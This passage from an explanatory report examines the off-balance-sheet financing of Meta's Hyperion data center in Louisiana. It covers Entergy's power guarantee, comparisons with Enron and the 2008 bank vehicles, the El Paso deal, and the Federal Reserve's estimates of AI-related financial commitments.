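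Entergy replied at a Louisiana Public Service Commission hearing on February 25 (*LPSC B&E Open Session*, 2026). Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, said Laidley was bound for 15 years whatever Meta's lease allowed. Skylar Rosenbloom, a lawyer for Entergy, said the word "parent" appeared only in the guarantee's heading and that nothing in the text required Meta to own Laidley. The commission's staff counsel, Dana Shelton, had read a law firm's opinion that the guarantee was enforceable under New York law, though Entergy had not placed the opinion on the public record.

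At the hearing, Miller made the stronger point that the guarantee Meta had delivered covered only Laidley's contribution to construction costs, not the 15-year electricity contract. Hand agreed, and said Meta had to provide a second guarantee before that contract took effect, which Entergy expected in December 2026, or the campus would get no power. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission's staff, added that Entergy, not its customers, would bear the cost if Meta failed to provide it. That is a reasonable safeguard, but as of February Meta had yet to deliver the second guarantee, which was the main protection against an exit in 2033.

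The staff considered the motion a late request to reopen the case and advised against acting on it. Kearney (2026), in *Louisiana utility regulator denies request for probe of Meta data center deal*, reported the outcome as a denial, citing the groups' lawyers. The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from February 25, 2026 Open Session* (2026) records that the commission "declined to take action". Davante Lewis, the commissioner who had opposed the gas plants in 2025, said he saw significant protections in the guarantee. The commission can still investigate if new information emerges.

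Some of the risk to customers has little to do with Meta's lease. The gap between a 15-year contract and power plants that last 30 years existed before Blue Owl was involved. Entergy says the plants could serve everyone after 15 years as it retires older ones, according to Richland Today. Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* adds that, even if Meta stays, all of Entergy's customers will pay more than half a billion dollars for transmission lines built solely for the campus.

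Entergy's reassurance to its customers complicates Meta's accounting. If Meta guarantees the 15-year contract and leaves in 2033, it could be liable for about eight more years of electricity charges unless someone else takes over the campus. Meta would have to weigh that added reason to renew when it determines the lease term for its accounts. Meta does not list a guarantee to Entergy among the components of its $45.99 billion maximum exposure, and the public version of the guarantee omits the limit on what Meta could owe.

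## Comparisons with Enron and 2008, and the replies

Critics of off-balance-sheet AI financing often compare it with the vehicles that helped bring down the energy company Enron in 2001, or with those that banks had to rescue in 2007 and 2008. The Enron comparison suggests deception, whereas the 2008 comparison suggests that even without deception, a risk lawfully moved off the balance sheet comes back in bad times.

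Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, wrote that five technology companies were using "the trick that toppled Enron", but called it perfectly legal. Elizabeth Warren and three other US senators made a related complaint, without mentioning Enron, in a letter of January 22, 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They called a growing share of AI financing "convoluted and opaque", gave Hyperion as the example, and argued that its structure makes Meta look less indebted than it is and lets it borrow more than it otherwise could. They sent the letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as chair of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of federal regulators, and asked for a formal investigation. In June, Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would direct a Treasury research office to collect data on financial companies' AI exposures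 (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act*, 2026).

Sean Shin drew the parallel with the financial crisis in *The growing financial risks from this AI boom*, an October 2026 opinion article in The Straits Times that also uses Hyperion as its example. In Shin's view, moving risks off balance sheets suggests that a hard lesson of 2008 has been forgotten in the AI boom.

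### How the earlier vehicles worked

In the 1990s, a US company could generally keep an SPV out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the SPV and put at least 3% of its capital at risk. The rest could be debt. Enron relied heavily on this rule and sometimes broke it. An Enron employee ran Chewco, a vehicle formed in 1997, and Enron's own cash backed more than half of the supposedly independent equity. When Enron consolidated Chewco and a related partnership in November 2001, it added $628 million to the debt it had reported for 2000.

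Enron used another group of vehicles, the Raptors, to insure itself against falls in the value of its investments. But the Raptors had little to pay with except Enron stock. Their outside equity came from a partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, and the partnership soon got its money back with a profit. In 2001 the investments and Enron's share price fell together, and the Raptors could not pay. By then they had kept almost $1 billion of losses out of Enron's results. The notes to Enron's accounts mentioned dealings with a partnership managed by a senior officer, but few readers could have worked out from them how much Enron stood to lose.

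The bank vehicles of 2007 had a different weakness, which was that they bought mortgage securities and other long-term assets with loans lasting only weeks or months, so they constantly needed new lenders. In August 2007 many lenders stopped lending to them. Some banks had promised their vehicles credit lines and had to provide the money, while others had promised little but supported theirs anyway, partly to protect their reputations. HSBC announced in November 2007 that it would take about $45 billion of assets from two vehicles onto its books, and Citigroup followed in December with $49 billion.

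After Enron's collapse, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led the SEC to require companies to explain material off-balance-sheet arrangements. In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board created the variable interest entity (VIE) category and required whichever party stood to absorb most of a VIE's expected losses to consolidate it. Banks avoided consolidating vehicles by selling outsiders a small slice that absorbed most of the expected losses. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the board replaced the expected-loss calculation with today's test of power and exposure, and abolished an exemption for many securitization vehicles.

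The 2009 reform tightened the consolidation rule after the financial crisis, but it probably helps Meta. Meta's guarantee absorbs most of the likely losses on the campus, which would have been a strong argument for consolidation under the 2003 test. Meta could not have answered then that it lacked power. It can make that argument under the current rule, though its control is open to dispute.

Synthetic leases are a closer precedent than Enron or the banks. In the 1990s many companies used them to finance offices and factories. An SPV borrowed nearly all the cost of a building and leased it to the company, often for five to seven years. The company guaranteed perhaps 85% of the building's cost at the end of the lease, which was low enough for the lease to count as an operating lease under the rules of the time. It could usually buy the building at its original cost. The company counted as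 the owner for tax purposes and deducted interest and depreciation, but its balance sheet showed neither the building nor the loan.

Enron made investors suspicious of these leases, and the doughnut chain Krispy Kreme dropped plans for one in 2002 after press criticism. The 2003 rules then forced many tenants to consolidate the SPVs or restructure. The lease standard that now applies to Hyperion goes further by requiring tenants to put the rent on their balance sheets.

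### How Hyperion compares

| | Enron's vehicles | Bank vehicles | Synthetic leases | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main asset | Enron's investments and stock | Mortgage and other securities | A building the tenant uses | A campus the tenant uses |
| Outside equity | About 3%, sometimes less | Thin | Often about 3% | Up to 10% of what Blue Owl's side raised |
| Debt | Mostly loans and notes | Very short-term | Due around the end of the lease | Instalments until 2049 |
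| Sponsor's support | Often Enron's own shares | Credit lines and voluntary rescues | Guarantee of most of the cost | RVG threshold of about $28 billion, falling over time |

Hyperion's physical campus is the easiest difference from Enron to defend. The Raptors failed because the Enron stock backing them lost value along with the investments they hedged. A fall in Meta's share price would not by itself damage the campus or release Meta from its guarantee. However, a collapse in demand for AI would hurt both the value of the campus and Meta's plans, though Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

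The outside investors are also independent of Meta. Blue Owl and Pimco won their places in a competition run by Morgan Stanley, and nobody has suggested that a Meta executive is on both sides of the deal, as Fastow was at Enron. It is less clear how much risk the investors took, because Meta's guarantee covers much of what they could lose. Their independence is therefore good evidence that the deal is not a sham, but weaker evidence that Meta has transferred its risk.

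Synthetic leases gave the tenant more of the gains than Hyperion gives Meta, because a tenant that could buy its building at the original cost would keep any rise in value. The published Hyperion terms contain no such option, and Blue Owl's side would receive 80% of any gain on the campus. Meta's guarantee against a fall in value is larger than the typical synthetic lease guarantee. It starts at slightly more than the construction cost, while the older guarantees left the lenders or the SPV's owners at risk for the last 15% or so of the cost.

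Defenders of the financing reply that Meta disclosed it. "Enron's crime was hiding them," the analyst Gil Luria told Bloomberg Law in an interview quoted by Stanciuc. Meta announced the venture, described the guarantee and now publishes its maximum exposure every quarter. The senators' own example also weakens their claim that the structure "conceals" Meta's condition. The bond sale they cite, of up to $30 billion, came days after Meta announced the venture, so the buyers could take Hyperion into account.

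"Opaque" is a fairer word than "conceals". Moody's argued in February 2026 that hyperscalers' disclosures may not show the full picture, and Meta's notes do leave out important details, such as how fast the RVG threshold falls, what rent Meta would pay after 2033, and who decides on a new tenant. Because Beignet sold its bonds privately, the contracts are not in a public prospectus either. Even the senators appear to have misread the structure when they described it as credit tenant lease financing, in which lenders normally rely on a long lease to a strong tenant. Hyperion's lenders have a four-year lease and depend on the guarantee for much of the rest.

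The biggest difference between Meta and Enron is Meta's ability to pay. Enron supported its vehicles with shares that became worthless. Meta's operations generated about $91 billion of cash in 2024, more than three times the full threshold, and the company could have borrowed the money for Hyperion in its own name. Defenders say this proves Meta was not hiding a debt it couldn't afford. The senators argue from the same facts that Meta borrowed twice and showed only half of it as debt. Both views can be right, because a company that can easily repay may still report less debt than its commitments would justify.

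The strongest similarity to 2008 is that losses can return to the sponsor. Citigroup's vehicles looked separate until their assets lost value and the losses fell on Citigroup. Meta's guarantee would likewise cost Meta nothing in good years but could cost it billions after a slump in demand for data centers. Most of the bank vehicles were also lawful, so the legality of Meta's deal does not answer this concern. A better reply is that Meta's obligation is written down and capped, so investors can estimate it in advance, which they could not do with a bank's informal willingness to rescue a vehicle.

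Hyperion's long-term bonds are an even better answer. The bank vehicles collapsed within weeks because their lenders could refuse to renew their loans. Beignet's bondholders cannot demand early repayment just because they become nervous. They can sell their bonds at a lower price, but that does not force Beignet to sell the campus. The senators cited Advait Arun's research when they described Hyperion. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reported that Arun had become less worried about a wave of data center loans falling due together, because large bond sales like Hyperion's had pushed back the repayment dates. Arun still worried about how few companies the industry depends on, and about mismatches between the lifetimes of assets and debts. Hyperion has such a mismatch, with a four-year lease and 24-year bonds.

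### El Paso and other guarantees

Meta used nearly the same design in July 2026 for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock-managed funds take Blue Owl's place, but the ownership split, Meta's roles and the lease lengths match Hyperion's. The venture expects to bring the first capacity online in 2028.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
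| Debt on the partner's side | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Initial RVG threshold | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |

In both deals, the threshold starts slightly above the debt. It follows the construction cost less closely, since it is above the cost at Hyperion and below it at El Paso. This suggests that the parties based the guarantee mainly on what lenders needed to get their money back. If so, the guarantee works much like a promise to repay the debt, although Meta would owe only the shortfall in the property's value, and only if it left.

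Together the two thresholds come to about $41 billion, or roughly 70% of the long-term debt on Meta's balance sheet in March 2026. Meta would owe the full amount only if it left both campuses and both were worthless, which is extremely unlikely. But having two guarantees does little to spread the risk, because a slump that made Meta want to leave Louisiana would probably also lower the value of a data center in Texas.

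Chip makers have started to give similar support to their customers. Some guarantee the resale value of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, so that weaker companies can borrow against the chips they buy, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). In August 2026, Nvidia also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at a campus that SB Energy is developing in Ohio. Nvidia must pay if specified tenants become insolvent or fail to pay what they owe, according to the conditions quoted in *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Unlike Meta, whose guarantees protect investors against its own departure, Nvidia has taken on the risk that other companies fail.

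### What the trillion-dollar totals contain

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet liabilities at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, about eight times as much as four years earlier. Stanciuc, who reported Nikkei's count, compared it with the $1.35 trillion on the five companies' balance sheets and described the off-balance-sheet money as tied up in vehicles like Enron's.

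The US Federal Reserve published a larger total in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. For Nikkei's five companies plus Broadcom and Nvidia, it counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer must pay for an agreed quantity even if some of it goes unused. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, noted that none of the five previous editions had a section on data center financing.

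"Hidden debt" is a misleading name for figures like Nikkei's off-balance-sheet total. The Fed put these seven companies' recorded debt at around $800 billion, so Nikkei's $1.35 trillion for only five of them must include liabilities that the Fed doesn't count as debt. Nikkei's off-balance-sheet total may be just as broad.

The Fed warned that its $3 trillion figure is undiscounted and not directly comparable with debt. For example, a lease at $1 billion a year for 15 years adds $15 billion to the total, but at a 5% discount rate those payments are worth about $10.4 billion today. The companies also get something for most of this money, such as electricity, chips or the use of a building.

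Cape Fear Advisors, a financial newsletter, rebuilt the total from the companies' own filings for dates close to June 30, 2026, and arrived at $3.18 trillion:

| Type of commitment | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% |
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | 36% |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $115 billion | 4% |

For the five companies in Nikkei's study, the guarantees come to about $83 billion, or 5% of Nikkei's $1.65 trillion, so it is unlikely that Enron-style vehicles hold most of the money. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee came too late to be included and would raise the share to about 7%. Adding El Paso would hardly change that. Alphabet alone accounts for $707 billion of the purchase contracts, which include content as well as energy and supplies, so part of the supposed AI total may be unrelated to AI.

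The 4% figure, however, understates the risk. Unlike a payment for electricity, a payment on a guarantee usually gets the company nothing it wants, and it comes due when business is already bad. Leases also spread risk to other companies, because developers borrow against them. At Hyperion, the guarantee and the first-term rent together would add about $40 billion to a total like the Fed's, even though the bonds come to only $27.3 billion. The sum of maximum commitments is therefore a poor estimate of the debt that depends on these companies, and it can be too high or too low.

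### Who would bear the losses

At Hyperion, any losses that Meta's guarantee did not cover would fall first on Blue Owl's funds and then on the bondholders. Some of the money at risk in deals like this belongs to ordinary savers. The Senate Banking Committee letter says that state pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania had invested in Blue Owl's $7 billion digital infrastructure fund, though the senators did not connect that fund to Hyperion.

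The Fed warns that large technology companies across the industry may absorb losses from weaker ones in a downturn, and that their exposure may be well above what their balance sheets show. According to Lichtenberg, the owners of the riskier debt include high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies, which are investment funds that lend mainly to smaller firms. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the sector. That figure includes lending to financially strong technology companies and to utilities, so it measures the banks' involvement rather than their potential losses.

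The senators expected trouble to start with companies like CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and has no other large business to fall back on. They feared that defaults could then lead to runs, forced sales and a general shortage of credit. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave a calmer assessment in a speech on November 16, 2026. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reported that he was less concerned about direct losses because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. But debt issued for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the amount for all of 2023, so the debt may not stay limited for long.

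Barr worried more about how investors would react. Hedge funds have borrowed heavily, and a sharp fall in prices could force them to sell, which would push prices down further. Complicated financing makes this worse because, in Barr's words, "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who can't tell which funds or insurers hold the bad loans have a reason to sell their stakes in all of them. In 2007, lenders likewise abandoned sound vehicles along with the ones that owned bad mortgages.

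Large cloud companies and chip makers have put more than $100 billion into AI developers and cloud start-ups, which spend much of it on their investors' chips and computing services. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that this circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge. It could also expose several guarantors to claims in the same year. Meta could comfortably pay for Hyperion by itself, but its guarantee would most likely fall due when Nvidia, Alphabet and Broadcom were paying on theirs and few buyers wanted a data center.
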